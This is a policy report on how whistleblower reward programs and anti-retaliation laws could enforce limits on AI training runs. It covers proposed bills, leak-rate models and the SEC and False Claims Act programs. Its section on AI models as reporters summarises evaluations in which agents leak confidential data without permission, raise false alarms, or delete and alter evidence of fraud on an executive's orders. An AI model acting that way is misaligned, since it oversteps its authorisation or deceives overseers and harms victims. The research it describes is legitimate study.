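# Whistleblower rewards and protections as a way to enforce limits on AI development

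## What whistleblower laws are and why limits on AI development might rely on them

A whistleblower is someone with inside knowledge of an organisation who reports suspected wrongdoing there to a person or body able to act on it. Governments use these reports to uncover fraud, safety violations and other misconduct that inspectors would otherwise miss. Whistleblower laws try to encourage more reports, mainly through rewards and protection from retaliation. A reward program, also called a bounty, pays whistleblowers, usually with a share of the money the government recovers from the offender. An anti-retaliation law forbids employers to punish whistleblowers, for example by dismissing or demoting them, and gives whistleblowers a remedy if employers do so anyway.

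American securities law combines rewards with protections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanction that results from their tip, and Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids their employers to retaliate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a similar office for the AI industry, which would receive and investigate tips and offer rewards or protection to the people who send them. Such an office is well suited to enforcing limits on AI development. If a government forbids certain training, the people most likely to know of a breach are employees and contractors of the developer (the company or other body that trains the model) and staff at the firms that supply its chips, cloud computing or power.

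Whistleblower laws normally protect only people who make a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose subject, author and recipient all meet the statute's conditions. Leaking to the press usually falls outside these laws because a journalist is not usually an eligible recipient. A news story by itself also earns no share of a penalty, so leakers rely on secrecy instead. Four people in Beri and Baker's 30 cases sought anonymity, and all four had gone to journalists or, in Chelsea Manning's case, to WikiLeaks. Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, both lost their anonymity. A leak can still bring an issue to public attention, but leaks about AI carry a particular risk because documents that prove a forbidden training run may also describe how to repeat it.

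An employee can also resign in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic in 2026, warned in a series of posts that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The warnings quoted in the article are about where the technology is heading. They may move public opinion, but they don't give a regulator a particular violation to investigate. A person who resigns also loses access to any later evidence.

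### Kinds of development limit

A development limit is a legal restriction on building AI systems. One form is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 100,000 AI chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second would together perform 4×10^19 per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

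Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability, since the most capable systems tend to have the largest training runs. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust an existing model. Under such a rule, a developer could cross a threshold in several modest steps, and an employee who saw only one of them might not realise it.

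Other proposals define the limit by what a system can do. A bill that Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar unveiled in September 2026 would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Definitions like these track the danger more closely than a compute figure does, but they are harder for an insider to apply. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a half-trained model meets them, whereas somebody at the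 company has recorded the number of operations.

The same bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before public deployment.

Two other bills rely on stop orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026),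 that bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore probably not cover a secret training run.

Other limits are indirect. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would halt the construction of new data centres but still let developers train in the ones they have. Treaty drafts such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would hold states to FLOP thresholds.

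### What is law today

All of these were still proposals in early December 2026. No single federal statute in the United States specifically targets developers of highly capable AI, and no general rule requires them to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as a Reuters explainer on CNA reported in September.

Some states have gone further by requiring disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as letting companies design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A developer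 that meets its disclosure duties under these laws may train as large a model as it likes. The EU AI Act likewise attaches duties to the largest general-purpose models without capping their size.

This could change, but probably not soon. Democrats, who have sponsored most of the stricter bills, won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. But President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, holds the veto until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act among the bipartisan measures that the 60-vote rule favours. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is reworking the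 bill and may proceed without the other. The closest that bills with bipartisan support in Congress come to limiting development is therefore a stop order, which restricts developers only once an official issues it.

### Why a hidden violation is hard to see from outside

If a legislature did pass a cap or a ban, someone would have to find the developers who broke it. A large training run needs a large data centre. Outsiders can see the building and estimate its power use, but they cannot easily tell what the chips inside are doing. Most chips that run finished AI models for users (inference) can also train new ones, so a company that claims to be doing only inference could be hiding a prohibited training run. Inspections and continuous monitoring might reveal this, as MIRI notes, but only where a government has the right to carry them out.

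Smaller-scale research leaves even less to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that AI research is harder to detect than past covert weapons programs, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. A company can also use a secret model internally for months without releasing it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the capabilities of such systems as harder to monitor than those of public ones.

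An insider can skip most of this inference from power bills and satellite images, because she may have seen the training logs or heard the plan in a meeting. In at least 90 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower worked for the organisation that committed the wrongdoing, and at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The SEC reports a lower share of insiders among its whistleblowers, at 62 percent. Some AI staff also appear to favour strict limits. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the superintelligence ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although signing a statement is a much smaller step than reporting one's employer. Whistleblower programs are also attractive for their cost and speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International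 Agreements About AI Development* gives them a high feasibility rating and a lead time of under a year, though these are untested judgements.

A serious gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how many violations insiders saw but never reported. Beri and Baker drew their cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so somebody came forward in every case, usually with success. Reports may also come too late. Among the 19 cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, whereas the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier reaches 10^26 FLOP in a month. An accounting fraud will often still be under way when a hesitant employee reports it, but a training run may already be over.

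### From a suspicion to a halted run

For an insider's knowledge to stop a prohibited training run, six things have to happen.

1. An insider notices. She sees enough to tell the forbidden run from ordinary work.
2. The conduct breaks a law. Some statute, order or licence condition already in force forbids what she saw.
3. The insider judges reporting worthwhile. She weighs conscience and any reward against her career, her colleagues' opinion of her and her own legal exposure. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases.
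4. A channel exists. Some office accepts reports on this subject from a person in her position, by a route she can use safely.
5. An authority confirms the report. Officials have the legal power and the technical skill to check it against records, machines and other witnesses.
6. The authority stops the conduct. It can enforce an order while the run is still going, or take control of the finished model.

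Rewards and protection mainly affect the insider's own judgement, and a whistleblower office provides the channel for reporting. The other steps depend on other laws and on the competence of regulators. All six steps must succeed, so strengthening some cannot make up for one that is certain to fail. Even if each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26).

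At present, the legal step is the one that fails. An engineer at an American developer who learned today of a secret training run, whatever its size, could not report it as a breach of a cap, licence rule or ban, because none exists. She also could not receive an SEC-style reward, which is a percentage of the sanction imposed, because there would be no sanction.

The kind of penalty a law imposes affects how much money is available to reward whistleblowers. SEC percentages applied to California's maximum fine would yield between $100,000 and $300,000, and that fine is for failures of disclosure, since the training itself is legal. The same percentages applied to the AI Kill Switch Act's top penalty would yield $2 million to $6 million for each day of defiance. The superintelligence ban would be the harshest of these measures, but the penalties listed in its sponsors' summary, up to 20 years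 in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, would not produce money to share with whistleblowers. To add rewards to such a ban, a legislature would have to add a fine or pay whistleblowers from another fund.

Insiders still have some options in the meantime. A company that conceals a training run may also break other laws, for instance by deceiving consumers about the safety of its systems. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue that deception, but the case may not stop the training. Some AI-specific statutes protect the jobs of employees who report serious danger, even if nobody has broken a rule, but this protection doesn't give anyone the authority to shut down the machines. If Congress passed a stop-order bill, a tip could give an official the evidence needed to issue an order.

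Suppose the missing law exists and bars any training run above 10^26 FLOP unless the developer holds a licence. The FRONTIER Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, both use 10^26 operations to define the models they cover, though neither forbids training above that figure. Suppose also that an engineer discovers that her company, which has no licence, is secretly carrying out a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. On the 100,000-chip cluster, the run would pass the limit on about day 29 and finish on about day 145. That leaves roughly 116 days in which the company is in clear breach and a report could still stop the run.

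## Who inside a project could recognise a prohibited training run

To report the run in this example, an insider has to know that the chips are training a model, that the total will pass 10^26 FLOP, and that the company has no licence. Many people at the developer and its suppliers would see some sign of the run, but far fewer would know all three facts.

### What each group would see

Training engineers, who write and run the code that trains the model, are best placed to know the size of a training run. They know the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of training data, measured in tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two numbers. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion tokens of data would need about 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the run in the example. An engineer could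 work this out before the run began. But she might not know whether the company held a licence, and could easily assume that its lawyers had obtained one. If the government published a list of licence holders, she could check.

Cluster operators, who keep the chips running and divide them among jobs, can estimate a job's compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long the job runs. They may not know what a job is for, but its pattern of chip use can suggest whether it is training or inference. Training tends to keep nearly all the chips busy day and night, whereas inference use rises and falls with the number of users.

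Finance and purchasing staff see the cost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips for 145 days would cost about $700 million, which is hard to overlook. But the invoice would look the same if the chips were serving customers or training a licensed model. It is stronger evidence when it contradicts the company's public account, for example if the company claims to have stopped training but still pays for a training cluster.

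Data-centre technicians and staff at cloud and power companies see hardware, cooling equipment and electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists local residents as possible whistleblowers. What these people see would rarely prove that a developer exceeded a compute cap, but it could prove a breach of other rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty under which whistleblowers would report undeclared chip clusters, chips diverted to secret facilities and new chips made without required security features, as well as oversized training runs. An electrician who wires an undeclared cluster has seen the violation, but to recognise it she must be able to find out that nobody declared the cluster. A legal duty to declare large clusters would therefore add potential witnesses,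 many of whom don't work for the developer.

Senior executives and company lawyers are the most likely to know both what the run is for and that it has no licence. They also approved the run, so they risk punishment themselves, and they usually have the most money at stake.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Research on conspiracy theories offers a rough way to estimate how soon one of these people would talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long groups of different sizes could keep a secret, mainly to show that supposed plots such as a faked moon landing would have collapsed within a few years. He assumes that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the secret. If N people know it and each has a yearly chance p of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is

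φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt).

The number of people who know a secret, N, can shrink over time if the secret concerns a past event, because those people die. A training run needs continuous work, so a constant N fits it better.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. For each case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then solved for the lowest p that fits.

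| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 per million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 per million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 per million |

He deliberately chose the lowest estimate in his range, roughly four leaks per million people per year, to favour the conspirators. The highest estimate is about 60 times larger.

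These numbers are weak evidence about any new secret. All three cases became public, so the sample leaves out secrets that people kept. Grimes concedes that this could make p too high, but he thinks his other choices more than compensate, mainly because he counted far more people than could have known. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000. For the FBI he counted 500 laboratory staff, although only 28 worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28, p would be about 0.4% a year. Each estimate also rests on a single exposure, and one event after six years is statistically compatible with leak rates that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

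The model also measures the time until the public learned of the wrongdoing, which can be much longer than the time until somebody objected. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the FBI laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it became a public scandal only in 1972. In both cases an insider objected years before anything changed, and a delay that long would outlast any training run.

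### The leak rate that a six-month run would require

Grimes's formula has a flaw that matters for short projects. Because φ is a probability, it can never exceed 1, so the formula caps the chance of exposure within six months at 39%, even if every insider is certain to leak during the year. A simpler version avoids this by using the expected number of reports per year, Np:

chance of at least one report = 1 − exp(−Npt).

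The two formulas give almost the same answer when Np is small. For a 50% chance of a report, Npt must equal ln 2, or about 0.69. If the period is six months, p must be about 1.39 divided by N. The table gives this value of p for projects with 200 and 20 knowing insiders. It also gives the higher p needed for a report to come within the 116 days when it could still stop the run in the example. The last two columns show the chance of a report at Grimes's lowest and highest leak rates.

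| Insiders | Yearly p for a 50% chance in six months | Yearly p for a 50% chance in 116 days | Chance in six months at 4.1 per million | Chance in six months at 245 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 7% | 11% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

With 200 insiders, the required rate is about 1,700 times Grimes's low estimate and 28 times his high one. With 20 insiders, both multiples are ten times larger. The gap narrows if p describes only people who really knew. The 0.4% rate for the 28 FBI examiners is more than half of what a 200-person project would need, but still far below what a 20-person project would need.

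Insiders at an AI developer may also be more willing to report than intelligence staff were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that people who take part in secret violations may fear the technology. That is plausible, but nobody has measured p for a prohibited training run, because no such run has yet been possible.

Both formulas assume that insiders act independently. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), also describes the process as memoryless, so a person who has kept quiet for three months is as likely to talk tomorrow as on the first day. Real insiders need time to notice, doubt and decide, and in a short run that delay uses up part of the period in which a report would help.

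Colleagues also influence each other and share the same employer. Suppose that in half of all such projects the staff trust their leaders so much that nobody would ever report, while in the other half each of the 200 insiders has a 1.4% chance of reporting per year. The average is still 0.7%, but the chance of a report within six months drops from 50% to about 38%. In large groups, everyone can also expect somebody else to speak, so that p falls as N rises. Colleagues who talk to each other may be emboldened by their numbers, which has the opposite effect. Once one person has reported, others may follow and corroborate the account, but this does not make the first report come any sooner.

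### What makes a report less likely

A developer that planned to break the law could choose its staff accordingly. People who objected to the project would turn it down or resign, and those who remained would be less likely to report it than people in the industry as a whole. The developer could also limit how many employees understood what the run was for. This would make it harder for staff to coordinate and fix mistakes, but it could reduce the number of people who knew the secret from, for example, 200 to 20.

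Fear of discovery also lowers p. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, lists a February 2026 news report that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to identify employees with access to leaked information. The tool compared news articles with the company's internal messages and documents. Such a tool would have no article to compare if an employee confidentially tipped off a regulator, but a nervous employee may not count on that.

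*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that governments set up anonymous reporting channels and run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join an unlawful project or chip owners willing to supply one. Stings could make recruitment riskier, because organisers could not be sure that a willing recruit was genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favours regular interviews with employees, which would give each of them a routine opportunity to speak. But interviews depend on the inspected party's cooperation, and an employer that hides a project may also hide the people who work on it.

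Automation of AI research could shrink the group of people able to recognise a prohibited run, even if no one intends to conceal anything. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that can, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All of these claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure.

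These figures don't measure how many people understand a given project. A company can automate a quarter of its research, keep all of its staff and do more. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on reporting by AI systems, raises the concern that employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct even if they keep their jobs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few executives or officials could end up controlling the most powerful AI capabilities. If only five people understood a prohibited run, each would need a yearly reporting rate of about 28% for an even chance of a report within six months.

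### AI models as reporters

The AI agents that replace human researchers would see much of the same evidence. An agent that tunes the training code can read the logs and may find the planned compute total. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that developers give such agents a reporting channel, train them to use it, and instruct them to investigate innocent explanations before reporting and to avoid alerting a suspect.

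AI models have already reported apparent wrongdoing in simulations, at rates that depend heavily on their instructions. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, describes SnitchBench, a test by the software developer Theo Browne. Each model played an auditing tool at a fictional drug company, with access to email and to documents showing that the company had concealed deaths in a clinical trial. When told to "act boldly" in service of their values, the models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Willison attributes this largely to the instruction. The rate also varied by model, from just over 25% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 100% for several others.

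Models have been more cautious without a direct instruction of this kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from the two companies. All six occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders, but in the cases reviewed, they did so only when they saw what looked like very clear evidence of extreme, large-scale harm. Early hints and minor illegal acts did not prompt a report. An unlicensed training run may have no visible victims, so a model that behaves this way could treat it as a paperwork offence and not report it.

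Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an automated testing tool, examined what affects whether AI models report wrongdoing. Researchers gave models routine office tasks and hid signs of wrongdoing among the files. Models reported more often when they were working autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing. They contacted outside authorities only when senior managers were clearly involved, and otherwise tended to raise the matter internally. Senior managers would be involved in a company's own prohibited training run, so a model would be more likely to report it to outside authorities.

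The same experiments produced false alarms. Some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, even though the files said the activity was harmless. Secretive messages from staff seem to have been enough to make the models suspect wrongdoing. A lawful training run can also look secretive, because developers guard their methods from competitors. An agent that couldn't see the licence might report the run, and somebody would have to screen such reports.

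A more recent test is closer to the engineer's case. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models as agents in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company claimed that its new model could withstand a certain attack, although the same attack had defeated the model at a tenth of that strength in an earlier test. The agent could find the earlier result, and when it objected, the company's leaders told it to drop the matter. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs (about 3.5%), and seven of the models did so at least once.

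That percentage applies to a single episode in which the agent has already found the evidence, so it is not comparable with Grimes's p, which is a yearly rate. It also leaves out indirect help. In one run, a Claude model that could not send messages outside the company gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post to researchers elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, so the rates may not apply to ordinary use.

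Agents can also help cover up wrongdoing. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, assigned 16 models to monitor staff messages at a fictional company whose chief executive had apparently attacked an employee who discovered fraud. The executive then ordered the agent to delete the victim's messages. Twelve of the 16 models suppressed the evidence in at least half of their ten runs. Models tried to get help in only 16 of the 160 runs, ten of them with GPT-5.2. The prompt told the agents to protect the company's profits and obey its chief executive, much as a lawbreaking developer's prompt might. In 119 of 260 runs of a separate fraud scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that agents altered company records in ways that could hide evidence.

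A developer may run thousands of copies of an agent, but counting each one towards N would be misleading because they share the same training and often the same instructions, which makes them much less independent than human colleagues. The developer also controls both the training and the instructions. In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example, and Anthropic tells Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action on its own. There are good reasons for such rules while models raise false alarms about clean water, but they mean that developers currently discourage the behaviour a regulator would need.

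*AIs as Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have little incentive to install an AI whistleblower that could hurt their business, and suggests that regulation may have to require one. An internal channel would be of little use if the company's leaders had ordered the prohibited run, so the rules would also have to require a way to report to an outside authority. Even then, a developer willing to train a model in secret could disable the channel on the cluster it used.

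## How reward programs pay, and what a reward has to outweigh

A reward can compensate an insider for the risk of reporting a prohibited training run, but the amount she can expect depends on how the program works. The two best-known American programs differ in who brings the case. Under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the federal government, the whistleblower herself sues on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit). Under the SEC's program, she sends in a tip and the agency decides whether to act on it.

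### How a False Claims Act suit works

Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, filed a qui tam suit in 2019. She alleged that her employer and related companies had submitted false diagnosis codes to Medicare, a federal health insurance program, to get paid more than they were due. LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), a copy of the appeal ruling in her case, explains how such suits proceed.

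The whistleblower, called a relator, files her complaint under seal, so the government receives a copy but the public and the defendant do not see it. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a court can extend it while officials investigate. The government then either intervenes, taking over the case, or declines and leaves the relator to continue alone. It declined in Zafirov's case, and she litigated for several years without it.

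A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government intervened and 25 to 30 percent if it did not, along with her legal costs, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act’s Qui* (2025). A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud. The Act also bars a second relator from suing over the same facts, which gives insiders a reason to report early, since one who waits may lose the whole reward to a colleague.

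In fiscal 2025, which ended in September of that year, False Claims Act cases led to settlements and judgments worth more than $6.8 billion, the Act's highest annual total, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of this came from qui tam suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, up from 980 the year before. They had filed over 780 more by about the middle of fiscal 2026.

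Not all of that money has reached the government. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, which makes up almost a quarter of the annual figure. A relator's share comes out of the proceeds, so after winning she may wait years for her money or lose it on appeal.

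The engineer in the example would have trouble using this law, because a secret training run does not in itself cheat the government out of money. She would need a false claim for payment, which could arise if her employer sold services to a federal agency under a contract that required it to obey the compute cap, then billed the agency while breaking the cap. The Justice Department already pursues contractors on a similar theory when they knowingly violate the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts.

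Suppose the contract was worth $50 million and a court treated the whole sum as the government's loss. Tripling it gives $150 million, and a whistleblower's share of 15 to 25 percent would be $22.5 million to $37.5 million. But the company could argue that the agency received working software and lost little or nothing, or that the agency would have paid even if it had known about the training run. A developer with no federal contracts would face no such claim.

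A qui tam suit also leads to a payment rather than an order to stop training. The 60-day seal alone would take up more than half of the 116 days in which a report could still halt the run. Officials who read the complaint could use other powers in the meantime, however.

### The government's power to end a suit

The government can end a qui tam suit even if the relator objects. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran some of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government at first declined to join her case but later intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Writing for the court in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson*, Willett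 (2026) said the claims "remain the Government's to control".

An administration that wants AI developers to move quickly could end a qui tam suit against one of them on policy grounds, and courts must allow the dismissal in all but the most exceptional cases. A qui tam provision therefore helps most when officials are too busy to pursue a violation themselves, and much less when they don't want anyone to pursue it.

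The Justice Department has also made dismissal more likely. Since September 2026, its lawyers have had to consider dismissing each qui tam suit before they decline to join it, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces Significant Changes To Justice Manual Concerning Dismissal Of FCA Qui* (2026). They can now also seek to dismiss a suit that looks meritless after investigation, whereas the earlier guidance focused on suits that were plainly defective from the start. The department still acknowledges that dismissal won't suit every case it declines. An early suit under a new AI law, with an untested legal theory and highly technical evidence, could be vulnerable to this review.

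### The constitutional challenge

Zafirov's case became the main test of whether qui tam suits are constitutional. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it and became the first judge to hold that the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions violate the Appointments Clause. That clause requires the President, with the Senate's consent, to appoint "Officers of the United States". Mizelle reasoned that a relator uses the government's power to enforce the law, as an officer does, but in effect appoints herself.

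The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on September 1, 2026. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position established by law. The Eleventh Circuit found that relators do not hold a continuing position, so it did not need to decide how much authority they have. It compared them with a nineteenth-century surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee. The surgeon might do fifty examinations in a year or none, and the Supreme Court had held that he was not an officer. Similarly, a relator works on one case, is paid once if it succeeds, and has no successor when it ends.

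The ruling agrees with four other federal appeals courts, but Sievert, Harris and colleagues (2026) note in *Tick Tock* that the lower court must still consider two arguments. The defendants say that relators, who are private citizens, exercise executive power that the Vesting Clause gives to the President. They also say that the President has too little control over relators to see that the laws are faithfully executed, as the Take Care Clause requires. The government's broad power to dismiss qui tam suits is a good answer to the second argument, but it also makes the suits less useful when the government is reluctant to enforce the law.

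The defendants had until October 16 to ask for a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court. No report of either step had appeared by early December. At least three justices have voiced concern about qui tam suits, and the Court needs four votes to accept a case. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* suggests that the Court may be less inclined to take this one while the appeals courts agree and part of the case is still undecided. Appeals that raise the same issue are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. The Eleventh Circuit has begun to apply its ruling, and on November 12 it sent another qui tam case back to a lower court (Minsky 2026, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*).

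A new AI law with its own qui tam provision would face the same challenge. Congress could avoid it by paying for tips and leaving the lawsuits to the government, as the SEC's program does.

### How the SEC pays for tips

To qualify for an SEC award, a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). "Voluntarily" means she comes forward before investigators ask her about the matter. "Original" means the information comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. She can remain anonymous at first if a lawyer submits the tip for her.

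When a case ends with more than $1 million in sanctions ordered by the SEC or a court, the SEC publishes a notice, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. The agency then sets the award at between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. It pays more to people whose help was especially useful, and less to those who took part in the violation or delayed their report without good reason. Because the award depends on what is collected, a whistleblower whose tip bankrupts a company could meet every condition and receive very little.

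The program also limits when some of the people most likely to know about a violation can receive awards. Compliance officers and internal auditors generally cannot claim an award for information they learn through their work. They can claim one once 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior officials or learned that those officials already knew. In the engineer's case, a compliance officer who discovered the run on the day it passed the limit and waited the 120 days would report it four days after it finished. Another exception covers urgent harm to investors, but a dangerous model might not harm investors. An AI whistleblower program that copied these rules would need an exception for a run still in progress.

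Recent SEC awards have been modest compared with False Claims Act recoveries. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from $255 million the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). The average award was about $1.3 million. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

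Payments later recovered, with more than $88 million going to 25 people by August. Whistleblower Network News still describes the average award as historically low. Its totals work out to about $3.5 million per person, so its claim makes sense only if a few large awards account for most of the money. The amounts change so much from year to year that an insider cannot safely plan around an award.

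An SEC award also requires a breach of securities law. A developer might commit one by telling investors it complied with the compute cap while exceeding it, and the engineer could then report the deception. This route has become more relevant since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, because listed companies must make regular disclosures to investors, which the SEC polices. But the SEC would penalize only the false statement, and it has no power to license or halt a training run.

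### How other programs differ

Most other federal programs are variations on the SEC's. The commodities program is almost a copy, while the others differ in the minimum case size or in how much discretion the government has.

| Program | Share for the whistleblower | Minimum case size |
|---|---|---|
| Commodities (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
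| Tax (Internal Revenue Service) | 15–30% of money collected | More than $2 million in dispute |
| Money laundering (Treasury Department) | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
| Antitrust (Justice Department and Postal Service) | 15–30% of the criminal fine, at officials' discretion | Fine of at least $1 million |

The money-laundering program shows why a guaranteed minimum matters. When Congress expanded the program in 2020, it allowed awards of up to 30 percent but set no minimum, so officials could have paid a successful whistleblower almost nothing. Congress added a 10 percent minimum in 2022. The antitrust program, which began in 2025, still leaves awards to officials' discretion. It also covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service, because the money comes through a postal statute.

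Some programs cap the award. A 1989 American law on bank fraud limits a whistleblower's payment to $1.6 million, however much the government recovers. Britain's competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels to £250,000 in 2023. A cap keeps the public from paying far more than necessary, but it works badly when the best witnesses are rich, because £250,000 is a small fraction of what a senior AI researcher could lose.

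### The insider's choice

A simple inequality captures the financial side of the engineer's decision. She gains by reporting if

a·s·F + M > r·L + K

The left side is what she can expect to gain. F is the penalty, a is the chance that the government collects it, and s is her share. M is the moral value she places on reporting, expressed in money. On the right side, L is her career and equity loss if her employer punished her, r is the chance of that punishment, and K is her legal cost.

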